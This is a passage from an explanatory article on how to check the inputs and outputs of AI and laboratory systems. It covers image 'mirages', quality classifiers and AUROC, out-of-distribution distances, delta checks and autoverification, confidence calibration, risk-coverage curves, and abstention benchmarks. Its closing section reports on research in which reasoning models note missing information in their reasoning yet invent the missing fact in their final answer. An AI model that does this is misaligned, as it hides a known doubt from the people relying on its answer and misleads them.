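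Anthropic tests its own models for a similar fault, which it calls input hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of such tests, describes two forms: claiming to have tools that nobody provided, and inventing the content of missing inputs. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 93.8% of prompts that referred to missing context, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.8%. These results are far better than those on Phantom-0, although the two tests use different prompts. The models still failed on one in every 12 to 16 prompts. The flagship models of autumn 2026 are newer than any of these and may do better.

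In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages inside two open models. They recorded the models' internal activity as they answered questions with the image present, and compared each answer with the one the model gave without the image. They labeled the answer a mirage if the two nearly matched, and not a mirage if the model had said it couldn't answer without the image. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the internal activity.

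On a radiology benchmark, basic probes were right 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a general academic benchmark, they were right only 58% to 65% of the time. Probes that compared matched pairs of answers reached 96% or more on radiology, but a system in use has no ready-made pair to compare. The labels are also imperfect, because a model can read an image properly and reach the answer it would have guessed anyway.

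Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the wording of the question alone, or it may form an internal representation of an image that isn't there. Removing guessable questions from the training data would help only with the first cause. The team has not yet tested this explanation by intervening in the models.

### Presence, completeness and identity

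None of these methods is as reliable as a few lines of ordinary code. A program can count the files in a request and refuse to call the model if there are none. It should count them immediately before the call, since a file can get lost after a successful upload. If the prompt states the number of attachments, that number should come from this count. The same program can catch an entirely black image, because its pixels don't vary in brightness. Miah and colleagues detected nearly all their blank images with simple pixel statistics.

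A program may open a damaged file without reporting an error. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) built a system to detect AI-generated images and tested it on 14 difficult files. It correctly refused an empty file and a text file renamed as an image. But it scored a PNG image that they had cut short, and none of its detectors reported a problem. A safer method is to compare checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. If the sender's checksum differs from the receiver's, the file has changed on the way.

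The next check is whether the file holds the right kind of image and belongs to the right patient. Medical image files usually record the body part and the patient's name, which code can compare with the request. This comparison misses any mistake someone made when entering those details. An AI model is a weak backup, since one patient's wrist looks much like another's.

### Training a model to decline

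Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different mixtures of examples to find out which examples teach a model to decline. The table gives the share of unfit inputs that each version answered as if the image were right, and the share of correct images for which it wrongly declined.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | False rejections |
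|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Correct images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Correct and black images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0.4% |
| Correct, black and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Training on correct images alone made the model far worse at declining to answer. This matters because a developer who adapts a model to a hospital's own scans may well use only correct ones. Adding examples of unanswerable questions did little to help. The training data had to include bad images, and training on black images didn't teach the model to decline wrong ones.

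Ahmed and colleagues repeated their full method four times on this model, changing only the random seed. On the final test, false rejections ranged from 3.5% to 25%, and the versions with the fewest mirages had the most false rejections. A developer therefore has to test each trained model and can't rely on the method's average result.

One trained version also declined more often as the researchers blurred correct images. Its refusal rate rose from 22% to 75%, although its training included no blurred examples. Nobody chose the amount of blur at which it declines, and that amount may not match the point at which its answers become unreliable, so this behavior may not be a dependable quality check.

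### Image quality and AUROC

Many quality checks are classifiers that give each image a score, with higher scores for better images. Researchers usually measure them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of fit images that pass against the share of unfit images that pass, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen fit image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfit one, with ties counting as half:

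AUROC = P(S_fit > S_unfit) + ½ P(S_fit = S_unfit)

Suppose three fit images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unfit images score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a fit image with an unfit one. The fit image scores higher in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

In *Automated image curation in diabetic retinopathy screening using deep learning* (2022), Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues trained classifiers to sort photographs from a London eye-screening program. They tested the classifiers on other images from the same program and on 1,479 images from Portugal and Paraguay.

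| What the classifier recognizes | AUROC, same program | AUROC, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| The retina, as opposed to the front of the eye | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A view of the macula, the center of the retina | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| An image good enough to grade for disease | 0.985 | 0.918 |
| A right eye | 0.994 | 0.905 |
| An image that doesn't show which eye it is | 0.996 | 0.680 |

The easiest check worked perfectly on both the London and the foreign images, but the others did worse on the foreign ones. For image quality, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 1.5% to 8.2%. The foreign images were harder, with 29% too poor to grade, compared with 17.5% in London.

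The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.996 in London to 0.680 abroad. The London figure is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only two of the 1,541 test images did not show which eye was pictured. Only six such images were available for developing the classifier, so its failure abroad is unsurprising. A buyer shown an impressive AUROC should ask how many unfit images the test included.

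Mistakes can also carry over from one check to the next. The system flips pictures of left eyes before assessing their quality, so that all eyes face the same way. When it used its own predictions of left and right, the AUROC for quality fell from 0.918 to 0.896 on the foreign images but hardly changed on the London ones.

A single AUROC doesn't show which kinds of images a classifier handles poorly. In the London test, the classifier rejected 3% of the gradable images overall but 10% of those from people aged 80 or over. It accepted 14% of the ungradable images overall, but 24% of those centered on the macula and 31% of those centered on the nasal side of the retina. The overall acceptance rate was lower because the classifier easily rejected pictures of other parts of the retina, which the researchers counted as ungradable.

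AUROC also doesn't determine where to put the cut-off. Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*, tested a small classifier on 3,261 photographs from house-to-house screening in India. It took 38 milliseconds per image, fast enough to ask for a new photograph while the patient was still there. Its AUROC was 0.93. A strict cut-off missed 66 of the 825 ungradable images and wrongly rejected 554 of the 2,436 gradable ones, while a looser cut-off missed 185 and wrongly rejected 195.

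Such a classifier may be limited by disagreement among the people who label its examples. The two ophthalmologists in the Indian study used written criteria, including that blur must affect less than half of the image. Even so, their agreement was only 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier's agreement with one of them reached 0.69, but this doesn't show that it is a better judge than the other ophthalmologist, since it may have learned one person's habits.

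### Inputs unlike the test data

A developer can look for out-of-distribution inputs using the model's internal features, which are the numbers a neural network calculates from an image before producing its answer. Images that the network processes in similar ways have similar features, so an unfamiliar image's features should be far from those of the training images.

One way to measure how far is the Mahalanobis distance:

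D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the list of features for the new image and μ is the average list for the training images. Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The formula measures distance relative to normal variation, so a difference of 3 counts for little in a feature that often varies by 4 and for a lot in one that usually varies by 1. For two features that don't vary together, it becomes:

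D(z) = √(((z₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((z₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two features.

Another measure is the distance to the nearest neighbor, or more generally to the k-th nearest training image:

D_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the list of features for that training image and the bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. A larger k makes the result less sensitive to a single odd training image.

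Take an invented model with only two features and four training X-rays. Two front views have the features (0, 0) and (0, 2), and two side views have (8, 0) and (8, 2). The averages are 4 and 1, the standard deviations are 4 and 1, and the features don't vary together. Three new X-rays arrive:

| New X-ray | Features | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
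| B | (4, 1) | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| C | (8, 4) | 3.2 | 2.0 |

For C, the Mahalanobis distance is √((4/4)² + (3/1)²) = √10, or about 3.2. Its nearest neighbor is (8, 2), which is 2 away.

Both methods classify A as familiar, but they give different results for B, which lies halfway between the front and side views. B's Mahalanobis distance is zero because it is exactly at the average, although no training image is near it. With more X-rays, the developer could calculate a separate average for each view and use the distance to the closer one. The nearest-neighbor method flags B as unfamiliar without this step, but it has to store the features of the training images and search them for every new input.

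The developer still needs a cut-off, and a common choice is one that lets 95% of fit inputs pass. Ahmed and colleagues set a cut-off this way for a different check, which tests whether an image supports the question. On test images built the same way, it rejected between 3.8% and 7.1% of the fit images, close to the intended 5%. The rate may be further from 5% at a hospital with different patients or cameras.

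Recent benchmark results show that a strange image is much easier to detect than a subtly wrong one. Miah and colleagues use CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same set of features, to measure how closely an image matches the question. This adds about 0.17 seconds to a model call of 2.7 seconds. The AUROC for telling right images from wrong ones was 0.905 when the wrong image came from another field and 0.740 when it came from the same field. On one chest X-ray benchmark, the same-field AUROC was 0.497, no better than guessing.

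They also trained a detector on labeled examples, combining this measure with others. When they left that chest X-ray benchmark out of its training, the detector accepted about a third of the benchmark's unfit inputs, so a detector's test results may not hold for kinds of input it hasn't been tested on.

Distance from the training data is also only an indirect guide to error. An X-ray of a wrist with a metal plate may look very unusual even though the fracture beside the plate is obvious. Rejecting everything unusual could exclude the sickest patients. In the retinal study, about 4% of the London images showed sight-threatening disease, compared with 49% of the foreign ones. A detector trained on the London images might flag diseased eyes simply because they were rare in those images.

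An image may look familiar but lack something the model relies on. Singh and colleagues first tested their system on 2,000 pictures of faces, and its best detector had an AUROC of 0.9961. They later found that all the real photographs they checked shared one set of JPEG compression settings, and all the AI-generated ones shared another. The detectors may have learned to recognize the compression, in which case re-saving a picture with different settings could mislead them, even though the picture would look the same to a person.

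On 80 screenshots, the same detector's AUROC was 0.4563. With so few images, the true value could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.59. Either the change of subject or the loss of the compression clue could explain the drop. The full system classified about half of the screenshots correctly, while always answering "real" would have been correct for 62.5% of them. Its detectors could not recognize unfamiliar images, so they scored every screenshot and reported no failures.

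### When a failed check counts as a pass

Checks are software and can break. In the first version of Singh and colleagues' system, a detector that couldn't read an image returned 0.0. The detectors' scale ran from 0 (certainly real) to 1 (certainly AI-generated), so each failure counted as certainty that the image was real.

Replacing the zero with a missing value caused the opposite error. The program that combined the detectors' scores used decision trees, which send missing values down a default branch. Its training data had contained no missing values, so the default branches were arbitrary, and most of them led towards "AI-generated". For a one-pixel image, four of the five scores were missing. The remaining score was 0.019, meaning almost certainly real, but the program gave a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated. The system warned that some detectors had failed, but still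 reported this misleading probability.

Singh and colleagues propose a quorum rule, under which the system gives no verdict unless at least two different types of detector have returned a score. Counting scores isn't enough, because three of the five came from versions of one detector that prepared images in the same way and therefore failed together. The rule would have withheld the verdict on the one-pixel image. On a very long, thin image, two types of detector still worked, giving 0.28 and 0.22. Their average of 0.25 points to "real", whereas the original program had returned 0.9991. Singh and colleagues tried the rule on no other failures.

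A fault can also disable a check for every input. On Apple computers, a software bug made one of the system's three detectors return invalid numbers for all images. The system kept returning verdicts from the other two without warning, and one document scored 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another. The system now runs a dummy image through the detector at startup and moves the detector to a different processor if the output is invalid.

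The wrist X-ray hospital could make the same mistake with its blur check. If the program crashes and returns 0, the system records zero pixels of blur and accepts the X-ray as perfectly sharp. Every check therefore needs three results: passed, failed and did not run. If a check did not run, the software should run it again or pass the X-ray to a person. Testers also have to cause such failures deliberately, because ordinary images may never trigger them. Singh and colleagues ran 2,080 images through their detectors without a failure, and saw the faulty verdicts only when they made files designed to break the system.

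## Checking the result before it is released

Some unfit inputs pass every check on the way in. If a nurse draws blood from the wrong patient, the laboratory may receive a full, unclotted tube whose label matches the order. The only sign of the mistake is a result that doesn't fit the patient named on the label. Laboratories therefore check results as well as specimens, and developers can likewise check an AI system's outputs as well as its inputs.

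### Range, combinations and change

A laboratory checks that each result lies within the measurable range, where staff have shown that the method is accurate. If a result is above the range, the specimen may still be usable, because staff can often dilute it, measure it again and multiply the new reading by the dilution factor. An AI system that measures tumors needs a range too. If its developers tested it only on tumors between 5 and 60 mm wide, nobody knows how far to trust a reading of 140 mm, even if the scan is sharp.

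Some combinations of results are impossible. Conjugated bilirubin is one part of total bilirubin, a yellow pigment in the blood, so it can't exceed the total. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025) list this rule among their examples for Croatian laboratories in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*. Other combinations are possible but suspicious. Some blood tubes contain a potassium salt of EDTA, a chemical that prevents clotting by binding calcium. If a little of the salt gets into a serum sample, the potassium reading will be too high and the calcium reading too low, although the serum may look normal. Code can search an AI system's output for contradictions in the same way, such as a report that contains both "no fracture" and "displaced fracture".

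The delta check compares a patient's new result with the previous one and holds the new result if the difference is too large. Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it in 1974 to find misidentified specimens, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. A laboratory can set the limit at the reference change value, or base it on experience or on past differences among its own patients.

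Delta checks find misidentified specimens best when a test varies little within one person but widely between people. Rimac and colleagues recommend choosing tests by the ratio of within-person to between-person variation, and treat a ratio below about 0.6 as low. For MCV, the average size of the red blood cells, the two variations are 0.8% and 3.9%, a ratio of 0.21. Leaving out measurement error, the typical (standard deviation) difference between two MCV results is:

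Same person: √(2 × 0.8²) ≈ 1.1%

Two different people: √(2 × (0.8² + 3.9²)) ≈ 5.6%

A swapped tube therefore typically changes MCV five times as much as ordinary variation does. For potassium, the same calculation gives a typical difference of 5.5% between samples from one person and 9.3% between samples from two people, so many swaps would look like ordinary variation.

An AI developer can use the same reasoning to decide which outputs to compare with earlier ones. A wrist can break at any time, so a change from "no fracture" to "fracture" is no reason to suspect that two patients' X-rays were mixed up. But if a model measures the length of an adult's forearm bones, a difference of two centimeters from last year's measurement suggests that one of the X-rays is of someone else.

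### Autoverification

Autoverification software applies these checks to every result, releases the results that pass every filter and holds the rest for a person to review. The standard filters that Rimac and colleagues recommend also cover the analyzer's warnings, the hemolysis index and critical values. A patient with a critical value needs urgent treatment, so a person should confirm the value and tell the doctor at once. Software that releases results in real time should also stop releasing them if the control samples fail.

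The share released automatically depends on whether one counts results or tubes. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* reports that one laboratory's software released 71.1% of test results, but only 21% of tubes had all their results released this way. The second figure is lower because a person has to get involved if even one result is held. If a tube had five tests, each with an independent 71.1% chance of passing, all five would pass only 18% of the time. An AI system that answers several questions about each scan will have the same problem.

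It is hard to show that the released results are right. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (2026) describes a trial in which software released 4,540 results. Two senior technologists reviewed a random sample of 151 and found no errors. But if 2% of the released results (about 90) had been faulty, a sample of that size would still have contained no errors about one time in twenty, so the review can't rule out that many faulty results.

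Some laboratories now use machine learning for this step. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) reviews a study in which such a system passed 88% of reports and cut the median time to a result from 89 to 68 minutes, with a false-negative rate of 0.62%. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad want future studies to report false releases and false holds separately, because a false hold takes up time while a wrongly released result can reach a patient.

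Checking the result can also let a system reject fewer usable inputs. Titus (2022) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, changed its limit for hemolysis, the rupture of red blood cells, in tests for the enzyme AST. The AST released by hemolysis makes up a smaller share of a high result than of a low one, so the laboratory now accepts more hemolysis when the result is high. The share of AST specimens it rejected fell from 8.1% to 1.5%, which avoided 708 repeat collections in about a year.

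The hospital with the wrist X-ray model could similarly withhold a "no fracture" result when an X-ray is badly blurred but release a "fracture" result with a comment, because blur mainly makes the model miss fractures.

These filters can fail silently too. A new instrument at the Mayo laboratory sent a different hemolysis message from the one the old instrument had sent. The software did not recognize the new message, so until a technician noticed, it stopped holding hemolyzed samples for three tests. Sending a real hemolyzed sample through the whole system would have revealed the fault. Simulated data probably would not have, because whoever wrote the simulation would have used the old message. An AI developer should likewise send some real blurred files through the live system after every update.

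### Blood from the wrong patient

Conventional delta checks rarely find the mislabeled specimens they were designed to catch. *Delta check practices and outcomes* (Schifman, Talbert and Souers, 2017) covers 6,541 alerts from 4,505 testing episodes at 49 laboratories. Only 12 episodes (0.3%) involved a mislabeled specimen, while 77 involved interference such as hemolysis, 62 involved contamination and 51 involved clotting. Far more often, the alert reflected a real change in the patient caused by illness, treatment or a transfusion.

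Ford (2015) reports that, in the same study, investigated potassium alerts revealed a testing problem 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for creatinine, even though creatinine is much better for telling people apart. This is probably because hemolysis and contamination, which disturb potassium, are more common than swapped tubes. Staff also checked the current specimen 36 times as often as the previous one, yet the previous specimen was involved in 24% of the problems, so a surprising new result may be correct and the earlier one wrong.

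Machine-learning models compare several tests at once. In *Identifying mislabelled samples*, the best model classified 92.1% of cases correctly, compared with 77.8% for laboratory staff. In *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) trained models on blood counts from a German hospital. They simulated errors by swapping results between patients on the same ward on the same day, until about half of the pairs were mismatched. With all nine blood-count measurements, the AUROC was 0.979.

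Real errors are rare, so most of the model's alarms would be false despite its high score. Sürmeli and colleagues calculate that if 0.5% of samples came from the wrong patient and the model caught 80% of them, about 17% of its alarms would be real. Their figures imply that the model would flag about 1.9% of correct samples. Clinical Chemistry's podcast *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood*, about a similar model at a children's hospital in Philadelphia, gives a much lower estimate of one error in 3,500 samples. The table applies the German model's error rates to both estimates.

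| In 100,000 samples | If 0.5% are wrong | If 1 in 3,500 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-patient samples | 500 | 29 |
| Caught by the model | 400 | 23 |
| False alarms | about 1,920 | about 1,930 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 17% | 1.2% |

Doctors in Philadelphia told the researchers that they would act on the alarms only if at least about 20% were real. With a stricter cut-off, a larger share of alarms are real, but the model misses more errors. For the Philadelphia model, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report shares between 1% and 75%, depending on the cut-off and the type of blood count. A buyer of any AI error detector should therefore ask what share of its alarms would be real at the error rate the buyer expects.

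*A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection* (2023) provides the best evidence that such models find real errors. Over 22 weeks, a model examined 38,187 blood counts that had already passed a hospital laboratory's routine checks. Each week, staff tested the blood group and other red-cell markers of the five most suspicious samples. Of these 110 samples, 12 (10.9%) had come from the wrong patient. The true error rate among all the blood counts was therefore at least one in about 3,200. Nobody knows what share of the errors the model caught, because the other 38,077 samples were not tested.

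The Philadelphia team found that the model flagged fewer samples as errors after the hospital began scanning barcodes on both patient and tube at the bedside. This suggests that many of the model's earlier alarms were correct, and that a bedside check can prevent errors that are hard to detect afterwards.

### Confidence scores

A delta check relies on evidence from outside the measurement, the patient's previous result. In selective prediction, the evidence is usually a confidence score that the model gives each answer, and the system releases the answer only if the score reaches a cut-off.

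The simplest score is the maximum class probability. A classifier first calculates a number zᵢ for each possible answer, then converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a model gives an X-ray a score of 3 for "fracture" and 1 for "no fracture", its probability of a fracture is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. The model's confidence is the larger of the two probabilities, so it is also 88%. *ShiftGuard* (2026) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with showing that this confidence score is a strong baseline for detecting errors, and notes that large comparisons keep finding simple scores hard to beat for well-trained classifiers.

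Agreement among several models gives another score. A developer trains the same kind of model several times from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. If three models put the probability of a fracture at 95%, 90% and 25%, the average is 70%, whereas the result would have seemed almost certain from the first model alone. But using three models triples the computation needed for every X-ray.

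Repeated sampling can produce different answers from a single model. For an image classifier, the developer can switch off a random part of the network on each run, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. For a language model, the developer can generate several answers to the same question and count how many agree. Agreement is limited evidence that an answer is correct, because models trained on the same images can share a mistake, and a single model can make the same mistake on every run.

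A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Developers often improve calibration with temperature scaling, which divides each of the model's raw scores, zᵢ, by the same number, T. They choose T on a validation set, which is labeled data kept separate from the training and test data. With T = 2, raw scores of 3 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 88% to 73%.

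Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a system can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence cut-off can separate its errors from its correct answers. Temperature scaling doesn't help with this. With two possible answers, it never changes how inputs rank by confidence, and with more than two, it often changes the ranking little. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that, on photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but did not bring the model closer to an ideal ordering of its answers, while combining several models improved the ordering.

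### A risk–coverage curve by hand

A risk–coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as a system answers more of its inputs. Suppose a model has read ten wrist X-rays. The table lists them from the reading the model is most confident in to the one it is least confident in. Each row shows what would happen if the system gave answers for that X-ray and all those above it. Generalized risk is the number of wrong answers divided by ten, the total number of X-rays.

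| Place | Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | No | 10% | 1/1 = 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Yes | 20% | 1/2 = 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Yes | 30% | 1/3 = 33.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.92 | Yes | 40% | 1/4 = 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.88 | Yes | 50% | 1/5 = 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.85 | Yes | 60% | 1/6 = 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.80 | Yes | 70% | 1/7 = 14.3% | 10% |
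| 8 | 0.74 | Yes | 80% | 1/8 = 12.5% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.66 | Yes | 90% | 1/9 = 11.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.55 | No | 100% | 2/10 = 20% | 20% |

The first X-ray cuts off the end of the bone, where the fracture is, and the model is 99% sure that there is no fracture. The last X-ray is sharp, but the case is difficult and the model gets it wrong too. The average confidence is 83% and the accuracy is 80%, so the model looks well calibrated overall. A confidence threshold of 0.6 would stop the error on the difficult case, but the hospital would have to reject every X-ray to stop the error on the first one.

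The usual summary is the area under the selective-risk curve (AURC), where lower is better. With ten predictions, it is the average of the ten selective risks, 0.303. If both errors had come last, the AURC would have been 0.031. Researchers call the difference, 0.272, the excess AURC.

Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors, which can make a worse model look better. The error in first place contributes 0.293 of the 0.303, because it counts in every row and the top rows divide by very few answers. Suppose a second model makes three errors, in fourth, fifth and sixth place. It is less accurate, at 70%, and it gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one in only 43% of pairs, compared with 50% for the first model. Yet its AURC is better, at 0.259.

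Traub and colleagues propose using the area under the generalized-risk curve instead, or AUGRC. It equals:

AUGRC = (1 − A) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Here acc is the accuracy and A is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. For the first model, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2² = 0.10. Joining the points in the last column of the table with straight lines, starting from zero, gives the same area. Averaged over all levels of coverage, 10% of the X-rays would end in an undetected error. The second model's AUGRC is 0.165, so the better model now has the better score.

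When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. On one dataset of small photographs, AURC rated one method above another that was both more accurate and better at ordering its answers. A few confident errors caused this, many of them on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labeled.

If a hospital still cares most about confident errors, since a cut-off is least able to stop them, it should examine those errors one by one rather than rely on an average. Both areas also include levels of coverage that no hospital would use, such as a system that answers only one X-ray in ten. Traub and colleagues suggest calculating the area over only the relevant part of the curve.

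### Confident answers to unfit inputs

A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 across the answers it can give. If a wrist X-ray classifier can only answer "fracture" or "no fracture", it will give one of those answers for a photograph of a cat, often with high confidence. Its confidence depends on the gap between the scores for the two answers. A gap of 2 gives 88% confidence, 4 gives 98%, and 10 gives 99.995%. An unfamiliar image can produce a larger gap than any real wrist X-ray. For example, if the model has learned to detect dark lines across a bone, the edge of a strip of tape might get a higher fracture score than most real fractures.

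Missing evidence can have the same effect. An X-ray that cuts off the broken end of the bone looks like an X-ray of a healthy wrist. Nothing in the image shows that "healthy" is the wrong answer, so three models would probably all give it.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that confidence became much less useful for deciding which results to reject when the data changed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports that models for detecting cancer in tissue images became confidently wrong on images from a different hospital. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under disturbances such as cloud and motion blur. On clean images, rejecting the least confident 10% improved accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank to zero as the disturbances grew, and for the most overconfident models, the remaining images had a higher error rate than the full set.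 The excess AURC rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 on disturbed ones.

Confidence was also poor at detecting the change itself. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) tested how well two measures recognized recordings made under new operating conditions. Classifier confidence had an average AUROC of 0.528, barely better than guessing. A measure of distance from familiar patterns reached 0.666, which is still weak because, when a recording from new conditions is paired with one from familiar conditions, it ranks them in the wrong order a third of the time.

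*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark of medical images in which no score performed best in every setting. A hospital should therefore compare several scores on images from its own scanners and patients.

### Which failures pass both checks

Input and output checks complement each other only if they miss different failures. Suppose an input check misses 20% of the inputs that would lead to errors and an output check misses 30%. If the misses are independent, 6% of those inputs pass both checks. If the output check misses every input that the input check misses, it adds nothing, and 20% pass both.

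Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, show that this overlap is common when both checks use the same network. Many detectors measure how clearly an image's internal features belong to one class rather than another. The confidence score already contains that information, so combining the two doesn't help. Shin and Kim found a more useful signal in the part of the features that confidence ignores, by measuring how typical that part is for the class the model chose. Combining this signal with confidence did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons under changed data. That count includes ties and doesn't measure the size of the gains, which were largest on naturally unusual photographs.

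Checks that use different facts overlap less, as these examples from the X-ray hospital suggest.

| Failure | Input checks | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| The file is missing | Catch it | Often miss it, because a model may confidently describe an absent image |
| The X-ray cuts off the fracture | Catch it if they test the framing | Often miss it |
| The X-ray is sharp, but the fracture is hard to see | Miss it | May catch it through low confidence |
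| A technician X-rayed the wrong person under the right name | Miss it | May catch it by comparison with an earlier X-ray |
| The same mistake, but the patient has no earlier X-ray | Miss it | Usually miss it |
| The X-ray is clear, but the model confidently misreads it | Miss it | Usually miss it |

Laboratories divide the checking in a similar way. According to AHRQ PSNet's *right patient wrong sample*, an article on a US government patient-safety site, laboratories stop 85% of mislabeled specimens before releasing a result, mostly by comparing the tube with the order on arrival. The true share must be lower, because errors that were never detected can't be counted. The late check still helped, since all 12 wrong-patient samples that the machine-learning model found had passed the laboratory's routine checks.

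Other errors pass both kinds of check. Laboratories often compare a patient's blood group with the one on record, but Grimm, AuBuchon and colleagues point out that this can't detect a swap if the patient has no recorded group or both people have the same one. Sürmeli and colleagues suspect that the swaps their model missed involved patients with very similar blood. Small errors are also hard to detect. *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025) concerns blood diluted with fluid from a patient's drip. Even mild contamination can change several results meaningfully, yet an earlier machine-learning model missed many mild cases, although it was more sensitive than routine checks.

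Sometimes the missing evidence arrives later. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* (2026) describes how all the cell counts drop in a contaminated sample and recover in the next properly drawn one. The second sample comes too late to stop the first report, but the laboratory can still correct it. A hospital that keeps its AI system's outputs could likewise correct an earlier result when a later scan contradicts it.

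## When language models and agents should stop or ask

The wrist X-ray model always does the same job, so a hospital can list in advance what the model needs. A general-purpose language model receives requests that nobody foresaw, and what it needs depends on the request. For example, *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) uses a question about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents per minute after the sixteenth minute, but the question doesn't give the earlier rate.

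A presence check, a file check and a quality check would all pass this question. The gap only appears when someone starts to work out the cost:

cost = 16 × (earlier price) + 20 × $0.20

The last 20 minutes cost $4.00. The first 16 cost more than $3.20, because the price was higher before it dropped to 20 cents a minute. A good reply would therefore say that the call cost more than $7.20 and ask for the earlier price.

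A request can also contain a false premise. If a doctor asks why a patient's second operation failed, but the patient has had only one, more information won't make the question answerable. The model has to correct the doctor. Other requests contain conflicting instructions, such as "keep it to one page" and "quote all 40 test results in full". Each is reasonable alone, so a rule that checks them separately will accept both. Developers therefore depend largely on the model to notice these problems.

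### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench, the source of the question about the dog's prednisone, from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They took 17 from earlier research and made the other three by cutting math and science problems down to the final sentence or so, which asks the question. The benchmark covers six kinds of problem: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a fact, or the user's intention is unclear.

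One study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, and measured the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained. A small language model judged the replies and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The share ranged from almost 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Large Llama models did barely better than small ones.

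Most surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, abstained less than the ordinary models they were made from. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1. It fell even in math and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning most heavily. The 24% figure comes from these two models only, though it is often quoted as a general fact about reasoning models.

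Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve abstention either. When s1.1 reasoned for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed about the same on one set of math problems and got worse on another. The results for o1 were mixed.

Part of the cause may lie in the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested successive versions of Tülu 3, a model whose developers published it at several stages of training. The early stages improved abstention on most kinds of question but made it worse when the context lacked a fact, perhaps because the training data contained few such examples. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention further. (How scoring rules reward guessing is a question for the next section.)

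Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, described when to abstain. Unjustified abstentions rose only slightly. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness.

### Models that find the gap and answer anyway

A model often includes a doubt in its written reasoning but omits it from its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026 conference paper) investigated this with five open reasoning models. The models were given math problems made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key condition, and told to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. Some failed by inventing the missing fact, and others by repeating their reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (word pieces).

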